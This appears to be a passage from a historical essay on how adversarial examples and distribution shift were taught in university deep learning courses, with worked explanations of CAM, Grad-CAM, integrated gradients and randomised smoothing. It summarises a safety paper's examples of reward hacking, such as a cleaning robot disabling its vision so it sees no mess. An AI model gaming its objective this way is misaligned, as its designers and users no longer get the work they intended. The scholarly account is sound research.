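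Pang Wei Koh, Shiori Sagawa and colleagues (2021) introduced *WILDS*, a collection of ten datasets in which the shift arises from a real use, unlike the shifts in repainted digits and sketches of dogs. In one dataset, a model looks for tumours in tissue slides. With ordinary training, its accuracy was 93.2% on slides from the training hospitals and 70.3% on slides from a new hospital. In another, a model identifies animals in pictures from camera traps. Its score, an average over species that balances missed animals against false identifications, fell from 47.0 to 31.0 at new camera locations.

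Koh and colleagues tried three alternatives to ordinary training on the tumour slides, and all three did worse at the new hospital, with average accuracies of 59.5% to 68.4%. Results varied by 6 to 8 points between runs, so the ranking is uncertain, but none of the methods appeared to help. One of them, which concentrates training on the group with the highest loss, did help in detecting toxic online comments, raising accuracy on the worst-performing group from 56% to 70%. In that case the training data already contained all the groups, and the model had only performed poorly on some of them.

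*LAION-C* (Fanfei Li and colleagues, 2025) has changed how lecturers should present these results. It points out that web-scale training data already contains blurred and compressed pictures, so most of the effects in ImageNet-C are no longer new to a modern model. A high score may therefore show that a model has seen such damage before rather than that it copes with the unfamiliar. The paper introduces six stranger distortions as a replacement and finds that the best models now match or beat the best human observers on them. In 2019, a lecturer could still use ImageNet-C simply to show that networks are fragile.

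In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (2025), Olawale Salaudeen and colleagues question the success of ordinary training. They argue that many popular benchmarks leave out the shifts that special methods were meant to handle, in which a misleading pattern in the training data stops holding or reverses. On such benchmarks, a model that relies on the pattern can still score higher than one that doesn't. If they are right, the 2020 and 2021 comparisons show that special methods rarely help on the available datasets, but not that they fail on the shifts they were designed for.

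### Advice for people who build products

Many students first learned about distribution shift as practical advice, without any of this research. Andrew Ng's online course *Structuring Machine Learning Projects* (2017), part of a widely used series on deep learning, has several videos on mismatched training and test data. His main example is an app that recognises cats. The team has 200,000 clear pictures from the web but only 10,000 blurry ones from users' phones, and the app must work on phone pictures.

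Ng advises against shuffling all the pictures together. If a team did that and drew a test set of 2,500, only about 120 would come from phones, so the test would mostly measure performance on web pictures instead of the phone pictures the team cares about. He suggests testing on phone pictures alone and adding the remaining phone pictures to the web pictures for training.

This creates a new difficulty. If the model does well in training and badly on the phone pictures, it may have overfitted, or phone pictures may just be different. Ng separates the two causes with an extra held-out set that comes from the same source as the training data:

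| Error on training data | Error on held-out data of the same kind | Error on phone pictures | Main problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9% | 10% | Overfitting |
| 1% | 1.5% | 10% | Mismatched data |

In the first row, most of the increase appears before the kind of picture changes, while in the second it appears only afterwards. The test is simple and needs no assumption about which distribution stays fixed, but it requires labelled phone pictures and only locates the problem. Ng acknowledges that there is no systematic cure for mismatched data, and suggests studying the errors and collecting or creating training data that looks more like the data in use. He also warns that artificial data may cover only a small part of what a model will meet, which the textbook's story about the game engine illustrates.

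Jeremy Howard and Sylvain Gugger took a similar approach in *Deep Learning for Coders with fastai and PyTorch* (2020), the book that accompanies the fast.ai online course. Early on, students use pictures from a web search to build a classifier that tells types of bear apart. Howard and Gugger then ask what would happen if a national park used it to warn campers. The park's cameras would send video, often shot at night and at low resolution, and would show bears from behind or half hidden, views that people rarely post online. They recommend introducing such a system in stages. At first, people do the whole job while the model runs alongside them. The model then works in a small area under supervision, and its use expands only later.

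Stanford's CS 329S, *Machine Learning Systems Design*, taught distribution shift as part of running a service. Its instructor, Chip Huyen, wrote lecture notes called *Data Distribution Shifts and Monitoring* (2022) and included a chapter with the same title in her textbook that year. She covers the three kinds of shift along with practical questions that theory lectures rarely cover, such as which quantities to log, how long a company has to wait for correct labels, and how often to retrain.

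Huyen warns that much of what looks like shift on a monitoring dashboard is caused by bugs. A programmer may have changed the units of one feature, or filled in missing values differently in training and in deployment. She also cites an internal Google review in which 60 of 96 failures in a machine learning system had causes not specific to machine learning, such as faulty deployments. Her warning is a useful addition to the statistical definitions of shift, because an engineer who applies importance weights before checking the pipeline may be correcting for an error in the data.

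These courses brought distribution shift to a different audience from adversarial examples, because students who never expected an attacker would still expect customers to use different phones. But the practical material often left out the assumptions that make a correction valid, and the textbook left out most of the work of detecting a shift.

### Statistics, medicine and general courses

Some teachers stayed closer to statistics. Rosenberg (2021), in *Covariate Shift*, taught importance-weighted training to data science students at New York University, starting from the definition of risk. In *Dataset Shift*, part of an MIT course on machine learning for healthcare, Sontag asked students what might go wrong when a model moves from a hospital in Boston to one in San Francisco. He also used national diabetes statistics to warn that labels derived automatically from records can change in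 meaning over time. These were specialised or general data science courses, so they show how the material could reach deep learning teaching more than they show that it had.

Imperial College London's deep learning course did teach distribution shift. Its tutorial *Covariate Shift* asks students to derive the weights, design a correction algorithm in words and find the case in which it fails. The tutorial's notation and much of its wording closely follow *Dive into Deep Learning*, and one of its examples is a prostate cancer test developed with healthy university students. It also writes the training risk with the distribution it has just assigned to the test data, much like the error in the textbook's middle version. Teachers had spread adversarial examples by reusing Stanford's notes. Reusing the textbook also saved work, but it may have passed on the book's mistakes.

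Soheil Feizi's topic list for the University of Maryland's *Foundations of Deep Learning* (2020) has a unit on robustness, covering adversarial attacks and provable defences, followed by one called "Relaxing i.i.d.", covering domain adaptation and out-of-domain generalisation. A model can use unlabelled data from the new setting in domain adaptation, as in the pneumonia example, but has no data from that setting in out-of-domain generalisation. The second unit's title presents shift as the removal of an assumption that students had relied on since their first lecture. Feizi called the list tentative, and his course was mathematical and centred on research projects, so it is weak evidence about introductory teaching.

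Lipton later taught both topics in one session of a general machine learning course at Carnegie Mellon. On 27 November 2023, Lipton and Chai opened a lecture on distribution shift with adversarial examples, including an attack that changes a single character in a text. The attack cut a sentiment classifier's accuracy from 90.3% to 45.8%, though the slide mislabels these figures as error rates. They then covered the pneumonia detector and the confusion matrix.

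The lecture separates "structured" shifts, such as label shift, from "fuzzy" ones, for which it cites the work of Koh and Sagawa. Researchers can prove that a method works under the assumptions that define a structured shift, but real data may not satisfy them. They can measure accuracy under fuzzy shifts on realistic data, without any guarantee that a method will work on the next dataset. Lipton and Chai told students that the assumptions behind the proofs were too rigid, and that nobody knew how well the methods would perform when those assumptions were only roughly true.

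## 2022 to 2026: how far the two topics have become standard

A topic is standard if most general deep learning courses teach it. There appears to be no census of syllabi that shows whether most courses teach adversarial examples or distribution shift, so the evidence has to come from individual courses. Following one course over many years can show whether its teachers keep a topic when they need room for something else. Comparing several courses from the same few years can show how much time teachers give the topic, but not how many leave it out.

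### One Stanford course over nine years

Stanford's CS231n is a good course to track over time because it has a long run of schedules and taught adversarial examples as early as 2015. Goodfellow's 2017 guest lecture does not appear in later years. In 2018, adversarial examples were one of three headings for the lecture "Visualizing and Understanding", alongside feature visualisation and DeepDream. Stanford's *Schedule* for 2024 lists the same three headings. The teachers then merged that lecture with the one on object detection and image segmentation, so adversarial examples are one of six headings in Stanford's *Schedule* for 2025. The *Schedule* for 2026 has the same six headings.

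| Year | Date of the lecture | Adversarial examples among its headings | Time from the midterm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 17 May | 1 of 3 | 9 days after |
| 2019 | 16 May | 1 of 3 | 9 days after |
| 2020 | 21 May | 1 of 3 | 9 days after |
| 2021 | 18 May | 1 of 3 | 14 days after |
| 2022 | 21 April | 1 of 3 | 19 days before |
| 2023 | 11 May | 1 of 3 | 5 days before |
| 2024 | 7 May | 1 of 3 | 2 days before |
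| 2025 | 29 April | 1 of 6 | 14 days before |
| 2026 | 28 April | 1 of 6 | 14 days before |

One heading doesn't take up much of a lecture. According to Stanford, CS231n lectures lasted 80 minutes in 2019. If every heading got an equal share, adversarial examples had about 27 minutes until 2024 and 13 minutes afterwards. The true figure was probably lower, because only one of about twenty headings in *Visualizing and Understanding*, a set of notes on the lecture, is for fooling images and adversarial examples. An equal share for each of those headings would be four minutes.

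Stanford's 2021 course covered adversarial examples two weeks after the midterm, but since 2022 the lecture has come before the midterm every year, so the topic could be on the exam. Stanford's *Schedule* for 2023 puts the lecture five days before the exam. The schedules don't show whether any exam included a question on the topic. In 2019 and 2020, the third assignment was due six days after the lecture and included network visualisation. It may still have required students to make fooling images, as the third assignment did in 2016.

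Stanford's teachers kept adversarial examples separate from the sessions on harm. In 2020, they followed the visualisation lecture with a guest session by Timnit Gebru and Emily Denton on fairness, accountability, transparency and ethics. In 2022, the course covered fairness under "Human-Centered Applications and Implications" and adversarial examples under "Perceiving and Understanding the Visual World".

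Distribution shift has no heading in any of the nine schedules, though some related topics do, such as transfer learning, which adapts a trained network to a new task. A course can teach something its schedule doesn't mention, but nine years without a heading make it unlikely that CS231n ever gave distribution shift its own session.

### A heading without slides

The 2026 schedule is misleading about the lecture on 28 April. *Detection, Segmentation, Visualization, and Understanding* (Li, Adeli and colleagues, 2026), the slide deck for that lecture, has 147 slides, none of them about adversarial examples. It has 94 slides on tasks such as detection and segmentation, 25 on transformers, the type of network behind most recent language models, and 21 on visualisation. It also omits DeepDream and style transfer, although the schedule lists both.

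Stanford's 2015 syllabus left out a topic that the slides covered at length. In 2026 the schedule listed the same topic but the slides left it out, probably because someone kept the old headings after the lecture changed. The lecturer could still have mentioned it without a slide or left it to an assignment.

The course may already have dropped the topic by 2025. *Object Detection, Image Segmentation, Visualizing*, a written summary of that year's recorded lecture, covers much the same material as the 2026 slides and doesn't mention adversarial examples. The summary is detailed enough to describe different kinds of normalisation layer, so it would probably have included any substantial discussion of attacks, though it could have left out a passing remark.

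The mistake also makes the earlier rows of the table less certain, because the three headings never changed between 2018 and 2024. Visualisation still had its own lecture in 2024. *Visualizing and Understanding* (Li, Adeli and colleagues, 2024) begins by explaining that networks with many parameters and complex transformations are difficult to understand. The heading alone doesn't prove that the lecture went on to cover attacks.

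### From attacking a network to explaining it

In 2026, Li and colleagues taught saliency maps much as their predecessors had in 2016, so students still learned the calculation behind an attack. Most of the remaining slides covered class activation mapping (CAM) and Grad-CAM, two methods that show which parts of an image support a prediction.

CAM applies to a network that ends in a particular way. The last convolutional layer produces K feature maps, each a grid of H × W numbers. The network averages each map over its grid, which gives one number per feature:

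F_k = (1/HW) Σ f_{h,w,k}

where the sum runs over all positions (h, w). The score for class c is a weighted sum of these averages, with weights w_{k,c}. Swapping the order of the two sums gives

S_c = (1/HW) Σ M_{c,h,w}, with M_{c,h,w} = Σ w_{k,c} f_{h,w,k}

The first expression sums over positions, and the second sums over features. The score is therefore the average of the map M, and each entry of M is the contribution of one position.

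Suppose a network has only two features, each on a 2 × 2 grid. The "fur" feature is 4 at the top left and 0 elsewhere. The "grass" feature is 2 in both bottom positions and 0 at the top. The weights for "dog" are 1 for fur and −0.5 for grass.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 4 | 0 |
| Bottom | −1 | −1 |

These four contributions average 0.5, which is also the score for "dog". A student who overlays the map on the photograph will see that the network's evidence came from the top left.

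Grad-CAM extends the idea to any layer. The programmer computes the gradient of the class score with respect to that layer's activations A and averages it over all positions, so that each feature k gets a weight α_k. The map is then

M_{h,w} = ReLU(Σ α_k A_{h,w,k})

where the ReLU replaces negative totals with zero. In the example, the gradient for a feature is its CAM weight divided by the four positions, so the weights are 0.25 and −0.125. The Grad-CAM map is 1 at the top left and 0 everywhere else. It has the same shape as the CAM map, except that the evidence against "dog" has disappeared.

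Grad-CAM uses gradients with respect to activations inside the network, which an attacker cannot set directly. A student who knows only Grad-CAM therefore has more to learn before writing an attack than one who has computed a saliency map, which uses gradients with respect to the pixels. The 2026 lecture teaches both methods but doesn't cover using the pixel gradient to attack the network, which would show how easily it fails. A student who sees the gradient used only to explain predictions may well come away trusting the network more.

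Pixel gradients serve as explanations in CS230 too, another Stanford deep learning course. Katanforoosh teaches saliency maps there along with integrated gradients, which average the gradient along a straight line from a baseline image, such as a black one, to the real image. The contribution of pixel i is

(x_i − baseline_i) × average gradient for pixel i along the line

The averaging helps when a score has levelled off. For example, let the score equal a single input x up to x = 1 and stay at 1 after that. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so x would look unimportant on a saliency map. Between 0 and 2, the gradient is 1 for half of the distance and 0 for the rest. Its average is 0.5, and multiplying by the distance, 2, gives 1, which is how much the score has risen. Flat regions like this had also stalled the gradient attack of Biggio and colleagues in 2013, so a lecturer could easily teach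 the explanation and the attack together.

### What replaced the visualisation lecture

CS231n had 18 lectures in both 2024 and 2025. The 2025 course added lectures on large-scale distributed training, diffusion models (a second lecture on generating images), and vision and language. These replaced the separate visualisation lecture and two guest lectures, one of them on OpenAI's video generator Sora. In 2026, a lecture on world modelling replaced the one on robot learning.

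Language models account for only part of this change, since most of the new material covers image generation and the training of large models in general. One of the three new lectures is directly about language, and distributed training matters for any very large model. In the merged lecture, the recap of transformers has more slides than visualisation and includes a remark on how the biggest language models are built.

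In 2021 Stanford gave attention and transformers their own lecture and added one on self-supervised learning, but it kept the visualisation lecture and the heading for adversarial examples. In 2025 Stanford's teachers shortened the visualisation section to make room for added material, and used the remaining time to teach how to explain predictions.

### How the slides travelled

Teachers at other universities have been copying CS231n for a decade, and they often say so on their slides. Su, at the University of California, San Diego, credits "Stanford CS231n, L13" in *Visualizing Networks, Fun Applications*. Visualisation was lecture 13 at Stanford from 2018 to 2020, so the material probably comes from one of those years. Su also gave a guest lecture in CS231n in June 2020.

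A University of Oslo lecture on "making new use of gradients" refers students to Stanford's 2017 visualisation lecture and the recording of Goodfellow's guest lecture. The slides give a reason: "No good text for this subject, research papers are the best source." Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville's 2016 textbook does have a section on adversarial training, but it treats the topic as a form of regularisation. Stanford's recordings were a better match for the Oslo lecture, which presents the topic as one of several uses of a gradient.

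In the autumn of 2023, Erkut Erdem's course *Deep Learning* at Hacettepe University in Turkey had a lecture that ran from transfer learning through visualisation to adversarial examples and adversarial training. He credits CS231n, Goodfellow's talk, a University of Amsterdam course and two tutorials as sources. Stanford's visualisation headings don't include adversarial training, so students at Hacettepe may have learned more about defences than students at Stanford.

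The University of Massachusetts has the longest record of reusing Stanford's slides. The schedule for *COMPSCI 697L Deep Learning*, whose dates match the 2016 calendar, set aside part of a December session for "Stanford cs231n slides not covered in our course". The teachers apparently treated Stanford's syllabus as a list to complete. In the slides for *Understanding and Visualizing Convolutional Networks*, Maji and Gan (2023) credit Fei-Fei Li, Karpathy and Johnson in a footer from 2021, and Li, Jiajun Wu and a Massachusetts colleague in another from 2023. Maji (2026) credits Li, Wu and Ruohan Gao for detection slides used in March 2026. The changing names suggest that the Massachusetts teachers have gone back for newer versions of the slides.

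Some of the material moved with the people who taught it. Li, Ranjay Krishna and Danfei Xu taught CS231n, *Convolutional Neural Networks for Visual Recognition*, in 2021. Krishna later taught at the University of Washington and Xu at Georgia Tech. Justin Johnson, who had taught the 2016 course with Li and Karpathy, went to the University of Michigan and was lecturing at Stanford again in 2025.

Washington kept adversarial examples in its visualisation lecture. Krishna (2025), in *Visualizing and Understanding*, starts with filters, features and activations, goes on to saliency maps and gradient ascent, and ends with "Adversarial perturbations" and concept vectors. Farhadi and Pratt (2026) used the same agenda in a lecture of the same title in January 2026, three months before Stanford gave a visualisation lecture without adversarial examples.

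The evidence from Georgia Tech and Michigan is weaker. Xu's *Instance Segmentation (Continued) Network Visualization* uses the same comparison of vision tasks as Stanford, including the dogs and the cat. Johnson's (2022) Michigan slides link to Karpathy's website at Stanford. This evidence shows that the lecture around adversarial examples spread, but it doesn't prove that the material on attacks spread with it.

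Stanford's influence continues outside these universities. In *Detection & Segmentation*, from August 2026, Batra (2026) told students at IIT Gandhinagar in India that one of their textbooks doesn't cover detection or segmentation, and referred them to a chapter of another textbook or to Stanford's CS231n notes.

Copying makes a count of courses less informative. If ten teachers adopt Stanford's slides, Stanford's teachers chose to include adversarial examples and the other ten only chose not to remove them. Copying can also spread a deletion. A teacher who downloads the 2026 slides will get CAM and Grad-CAM but no adversarial attacks, and may not know that the attacks were removed.

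### Courses with more time for robustness

In 2021, Levine covered distribution shift and adversarial examples in one lecture at the University of California, Berkeley. The next spring, the university's *Designing, Visualizing and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (2022) had three consecutive 80-minute lectures on distribution shift, robustness and adversarial examples. These lectures came after sequence-to-sequence models and before generative models, so Berkeley taught them as part of the main course instead of adding them at the end.

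Berkeley's order of topics also changes the reason for teaching adversarial examples. Stanford covers them because the lecture already involves computing gradients with respect to pixels, so a teacher following that approach can drop them without disrupting the lecture. At Berkeley, they follow two lectures on what happens when test data differs from training data, and a teacher who dropped them would omit the worst case of that problem.

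Robin Jia used a similar approach in a machine learning course at the University of Southern California. In *Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, Jia (2024) first shows how accuracy on ImageNet rose past the human level, then offers a "reality check" by asking whether models really see images as people do and whether they learn shortcuts instead of solving the task. He spends one session on adversarial examples and the next on spurious correlations, which are patterns that hold in the training data but may not hold elsewhere, like the roadside texture in the game engine's images. The second session therefore covers a common way that distribution shift causes errors, though its title doesn't use the term.

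Other general courses are closer to Stanford's. *Features Visualization and Adversarial Examples* (2024), a lecture for the course *Neural Networks and Deep Learning*, covers adversarial examples last, after feature visualisation and transfer learning. The University of Massachusetts course *COMPSCI 682 Neural Networks* (spring 2022) covers "Creating Adversarial Examples" in the same session as texture synthesis and style transfer.

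The table below shows six general deep learning courses since 2022. A dash means that the lecture titles and agendas don't settle the question.

| Course | Year | Adversarial examples | Distribution shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| UC Berkeley | 2022 | Full lecture | Full lecture |
| *COMPSCI 682 Neural Networks*, Massachusetts | 2022 | Part of a lecture | – |
| *Deep Learning*, Hacettepe | 2023 | Part of a lecture | – |
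| *Features Visualization and Adversarial Examples* | 2024 | Part of a lecture | – |
| Washington, Krishna | 2025 | Part of a lecture | – |
| Washington, Farhadi and Pratt | 2026 | Part of a lecture | – |
| CS231n, Stanford | 2025 | Listed, but probably absent | Not listed |
| CS231n, Li and colleagues | 2026 | Listed, but absent from the slides | Not listed |

All six courses have at least a heading on adversarial examples, and one has a lecture on distribution shift. The table has only two courses for 2025 and 2026, Washington's and Stanford's, and only Washington's slides confirm that teachers still covered adversarial examples. Washington may also have tested students on them. Krishna said in a May 2025 lecture that the exam could draw on lectures 2 to 12, and lecture 8 included adversarial perturbations.

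### Why six out of six is not evidence of a standard

These courses are a convenience sample, and most are easy to find because they mention adversarial examples in a title or agenda. Suppose that 200 universities teach deep learning. A search for "adversarial examples" would return only courses that cover the topic, whether 20 of those universities covered it or 180 did. A count of six out of six therefore shows that the topic is taught in several places, but not whether 10% or 90% of universities teach it.

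No weighting can correct for this, because courses that leave the topic out have no chance of being in the sample. The same problem arises with the street images when none were taken at night.

A better test would choose the courses first, such as the main deep learning course at each of 20 universities drawn at random, and then look for the topic in their slides. If 14 of the 20 covered it, the estimate would be 70%, with a standard error of about 10 percentage points. If all 20 did, the true share would be at least 86% with 95% confidence. Twenty courses would therefore be enough to tell a standard topic from a rare one. The survey would need to check slides because one based on schedules would have counted CS231n as covering the topic in 2026.

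Such a survey would need more care with distribution shift, because teachers use many names for it. Smola and Li called their Berkeley session "Environment", the University of Maryland uses "Relaxing i.i.d.", and Jia teaches spurious correlations. Others cover it under domain adaptation, generalisation or monitoring. Searching for "distribution shift" would miss many of these sessions. Adversarial examples have had nearly the same name everywhere since 2013, which alone can make them look more common.

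By the early 2020s, adversarial examples were a familiar part of general deep learning courses, usually taking up a fraction of one lecture. It is unknown whether most courses ever taught them, and one of the most widely copied courses now appears to have stopped. Some courses give distribution shift a full lecture, and a widely available textbook has a section on it, but there is little sign of a shared expectation that every course should cover it.

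### What electives teach

Adversarial examples may be losing time in general courses because students can now learn about them elsewhere. Columbia University already had an elective, *Robustness and Security in ML Systems* (Yang, 2018), in spring 2018. Language models cannot have been the reason for it, since ChatGPT was released more than four years later. The course began with a session on deep learning and spent the next two on adversarial machine learning, with the 2013 paper by Szegedy and colleagues among the readings.

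A University of Pennsylvania elective whose dates match spring 2024 devoted at least five sessions and a homework assignment to robustness. The opening lecture defines a network as ε-robust at an image if no change within the budget ε alters the label, and calls any exception a "bug". The later sessions cover adversarial training, randomised smoothing, formal methods and language models.

Randomised smoothing gives a guarantee that adversarial training lacks. The programmer makes many copies of an image, adds different random noise to each, and lets the network classify them all. The most common label wins. Suppose that the noise on each pixel value has a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and that the winning label gets a share p of the votes. Then no change to the image can alter the result if its Euclidean length is below

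σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a number of standard deviations. With σ = 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1 and p = 90%, the limit is 0.25 × 1.28 = 0.32.

The guarantee holds against every attack, including ones not yet invented, but it covers only small changes to the image. If an attacker changes all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by the same amount, a total length of 0.32 allows about 1.5 grey levels per value. Mądry and colleagues had tested their network against changes of 8 grey levels. Adding more noise extends the guarantee to larger changes but makes the images harder to classify. The programmer also has to estimate p from a limited number of votes, which takes many runs of the network for a single image.

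Formal methods try to prove robustness without voting. One simple technique tracks the range of possible values through the network. For example, a network with two inputs, x₁ = 0.5 and x₂ = 0.3, might compute the score 0.5 − ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and predict "cat" when the score is positive. If each input can change by 0.1, then x₁ − x₂ lies between 0 and 0.4 and the score lies between 0.1 and 0.5, so the label is always "cat". If each input can change by 0.2, the score can fall to −0.1, and the inputs 0.7 and 0.1 are a working attack. In larger networks the ranges soon become too wide, because the method treats numbers that depend on each other as if they varied independently.

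Vakanski's *Defenses against Evasion Attacks* (2024), written for an elective on adversarial machine learning at the University of Idaho, covers methods for detecting adversarial examples, adversarial training, and certified defences, which come with a proof. It also has a section on obfuscated gradients, which Levine's slides at Berkeley had left out, so the Idaho students were better prepared to doubt a claimed defence.

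Both electives had added language models by 2024. Alex Robey gave a guest lecture on their robustness at Pennsylvania, and Vakanski's course ends with defences against attacks on them. The older definitions need some adapting for language models. There is no obvious ε for a prompt, because a word cannot change by 3% as a pixel can. Language models have given these electives new material on robustness, but in CS231n the growth of large models has reduced the time spent on it.

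This does not show that the topic moved from general courses to electives. Evidence of a move would be a university where the general course dropped the topic when an elective took it up. Pennsylvania's slides are evidence against such a move, because they credit a lecture from CIS 5190, one of the university's machine learning courses. The elective's teachers built on that material, and nothing suggests that CIS 5190 dropped it.

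The difference matters because general courses and electives reach different students. Suppose a general course gives 500 students 13 minutes each on adversarial examples, and the university replaces that lesson with a robustness elective that gives 40 students five 80-minute sessions. The total rises from 6,500 student-minutes to 16,000, but the number of students who learn that adversarial examples exist falls from 500 to 40. Many of those 40 probably knew already, since they chose a course on robustness.

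## Why these topics were easy to adopt

Adversarial examples and distribution shift now appear on lists of AI safety problems as well as in deep learning courses. They are a precedent for teaching other safety topics only if teachers took them from safety research. If teachers already covered them as ordinary machine learning and safety researchers later listed them as safety problems, the case shows only how a technical topic gets into a course.

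### The safety agenda of 2016

In June 2016, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, proposed five research problems about accidents, meaning harmful behaviour that a system's designers did not intend. They illustrated them with an imaginary office-cleaning robot:

| Problem | What the robot might do | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| Side effects | Knock over a vase to finish sooner | The objective ignores the vase |
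| Reward hacking | Switch off its vision so that it sees no mess | The objective has a loophole |
| Scalable oversight | Throw away something that belongs to someone | Asking people every time costs too much |
| Safe exploration | Put a wet mop in an electrical socket | The robot learns by trying things |
| Distributional shift | Use harsh factory cleaning materials in an office | The robot trained somewhere else |

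Amodei and colleagues wanted a model facing distributional shift to usually perform well on the new data, and to detect when it was performing badly so that it could request human help or act cautiously. Some of them had trained speech recognisers on clear recordings and found that the systems often assigned high confidence to their mistakes on noisy ones.

They were wary of importance weighting because it depends on the covariate shift assumption that p(y|x) stays the same. Nobody can test this without labels from the new setting, since unlabelled inputs only show how p(x) has changed. Label shift is easier to check. Suppose a medical test reads low, medium or high for 10%, 30% and 60% of ill people, and for 60%, 30% and 10% of healthy people. Any mixture of the two groups has 30% medium readings. If half of the new patients have medium readings, the clinic can tell without any new diagnoses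 that label shift cannot be the whole explanation.

Amodei and colleagues also discussed estimating a model's error on new data without any labels. One approach assumes that different models make independent mistakes. For example, if two models each get a yes-or-no question wrong with probability e, independently of each other, they agree with probability

(1 − e)² + e²

If the two models agree on 82% of new cases, e is 10%, assuming both are right more often than wrong. But if both have learned to rely on the same misleading pattern, they make the same mistakes and agree almost every time, so the estimated error is close to zero. General courses rarely teach this kind of estimate. Levine's 2021 Berkeley lecture came closest to the second requirement when it covered calibration.

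Amodei and colleagues mentioned adversarial examples under reward hacking, one of their five problems, rather than as a separate problem. A robot might use a neural network to judge whether a room is clean. If some odd pattern gets a very high score from that network, a robot that searches for high scores may produce the pattern instead of cleaning. Goodfellow's car blueprint, which the network wrongly rates as fast, is an example of the same failure. Amodei and colleagues suggested adversarial training as a partial remedy. They also listed security and transparency as related problems, and cited work on visualising networks that overlapped with Stanford's lecture.

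Amodei and colleagues deliberately kept their agenda undramatic, arguing that accidents can be discussed usefully without invoking superintelligent machines. Olah (2016), announcing the paper in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, called most earlier discussion of AI safety "very hypothetical and speculative" and said that machine learning researchers had already thought quite a bit about most of the paper's five problems. The interviewer Conn (2016) recalled in *Transcript* that researchers at that summer's White House symposia on AI often insisted that talks should cover only short-term issues. Distributional shift suited such an audience because it already had a large technical literature.

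### Which came first

| | Adversarial examples | Distribution shift |
|---|---|---|
| Early research | 2004 (spam), 2013 (deep networks) | 2000 (covariate shift), 2009 (book) |
| Earliest known teaching in a general deep learning course | February 2015, Stanford | 2017, Ng's online course |
| Safety agenda | 2016 (within reward hacking), 2017 (separate problem) | 2016 |

Stanford taught adversarial examples more than 16 months before *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* appeared. Even the AI safety essay that partly inspired the paper, by its co-author Jacob Steinhardt, came out four months after the lecture. There were earlier calls for safety research, including a 2015 open letter that *Concrete Problems* cites, but Li and Karpathy introduced the topic in their slides by asking whether the optimisation they had just taught could "fool" a network. That question is the closest thing to a stated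 reason for including the topic, and it does not concern harm.

In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, published in November 2017, Leike, Martic and colleagues built small simulated environments for eight safety problems, with distributional shift and robustness to adversaries as two separate problems. In each environment, an agent sees a reward, while a hidden performance function measures whether it does what the designers intended. The researchers call a problem one of robustness if the reward matches the hidden function, and one of specification if it doesn't. Neither of the two learning agents they tested solved the environments satisfactorily. On distributional shift and adversaries, *AI Safety Gridworlds* cites earlier machine learning research, including the 2009 book on dataset shift and the 2013 paper by Szegedy and colleagues.

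Four years later, Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021), in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, divided the field into robustness (withstanding hazards), monitoring (identifying hazards), alignment (steering machine learning systems) and systemic safety (reducing hazards in deployment). They called robustness a long-standing challenge but argued that recent large models required new approaches. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) describes this agenda as broader than the earlier one, which focused on alignment and robustness, because it adds monitoring and systemic effects.

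Hendrycks had co-created the ImageNet-C benchmark, and Carlini had helped break the ICLR defences in 2018. Robustness therefore entered safety agendas partly through people who already worked on it. It is fairly clear that safety researchers took up adversarial examples after courses had begun teaching them.

The dates are less helpful for distribution shift, because Amodei and colleagues published their agenda before the earliest known sessions on it in general deep learning courses. Their paper could have influenced those courses, but the course content suggests otherwise. Ng taught distribution shift as a problem for people building products. Amodei and colleagues cite the 2009 book Smola contributed to, so Dive into Deep Learning and the safety agenda probably drew on the same statistical research. Safety research may have influenced some later lectures, but it doesn't seem to have brought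 either topic into the curriculum.

### Seven explanations

The table lists seven reasons other than safety why teachers may have found these topics attractive, and shows how far their statements support each one.

| Explanation | What it predicts | Evidence from teachers |
|---|---|---|
| A precise definition and a score | A topic enters courses after researchers agree on how to measure success | No stated reason; inferred from dates |
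| Tools students already have | A topic appears beside others that use the same calculation | Order of lectures, but no stated reason |
| A short, striking exercise | A topic with a quick demonstration enters before equally technical ones without | Stated by teachers of a language processing course |
| Lecturers who research the topic | Researchers teach it first and in most detail | No stated reason; inferred from who taught it |
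| Free slides and notebooks | Courses share material, and topics without any struggle | Credits on slides; barriers stated by software engineering instructors |
| No value judgement to defend | Topics that raise moral disagreements are harder to add | Stated about ethics teaching, not about these topics |
| Luck | A topic spreads because a widely copied course happened to suit it | No statement; inferred from copying |

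These explanations can all be partly true, and several apply to adversarial examples at once. Comparing topics that have some of these advantages but not others helps separate the explanations.

### Saliency maps had no score

Stanford taught saliency maps in the same lecture as adversarial examples, and both used the gradient with respect to the image's pixels. Like adversarial examples, saliency maps took little code and gave students a picture to look at. But they had no agreed score, so students had no way to check whether a map showed what the network had used.

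Topics do not seem to have needed a score to enter courses. Saliency maps had none, yet they entered at the same time as adversarial examples. Stanford's 2026 slides still cover saliency maps but no longer cover the attacks. Stanford was also teaching adversarial examples two years before Mądry and colleagues defined success for a defence, and its students made fooling images in 2016 without measuring robust accuracy.

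A precise definition was probably more important for the later, fuller lectures. Kolter and Mądry organised their 2018 tutorial around the min-max objective, and a whole session on attacks and defences would have been hard to teach without an agreed way to tell which defences worked.

The comparison is consistent with the idea that teachers add topics when students can already do the computation. But that idea can't explain why a topic stays in a course, since Stanford's 2026 slides kept the pixel gradient but dropped the attack.

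### Certified robustness had everything except an easy exercise

Certified robustness is at least as precise as adversarial training, and its score is more trustworthy because it comes with a proof. Yet it appears mainly in electives. One exception is the University of Maryland's 2020 topic list for a general course, which included provable defences.

One likely reason is the work it takes to show a result. With randomised smoothing, the student adds noise to many copies of an image and counts the network's votes. Even if every copy gets the same label, the student can't assume that the true share p is 100%. After n unanimous votes, the lowest value of p that is consistent with the result at 95% confidence is

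0.05^(1/n)

With noise of standard deviation σ = 0.25, the guaranteed distance is 0.25 × Φ⁻¹(p):

| Unanimous votes | Lower limit for p | Guaranteed distance |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 97.0% | 0.47 |
| 1,000 | 99.7% | 0.69 |

At 1,000 noisy copies per image, certifying a test set of 10,000 images takes 10 million passes through the network. An FGSM test takes about 30,000, because each image needs one forward and one backward pass for the attack and another forward pass to check the new label. Certifying only ten images would save time, but students would also need a network trained on noisy images, and their result would be a number such as 0.69 instead of an image of a panda that the network misclassifies as a gibbon.

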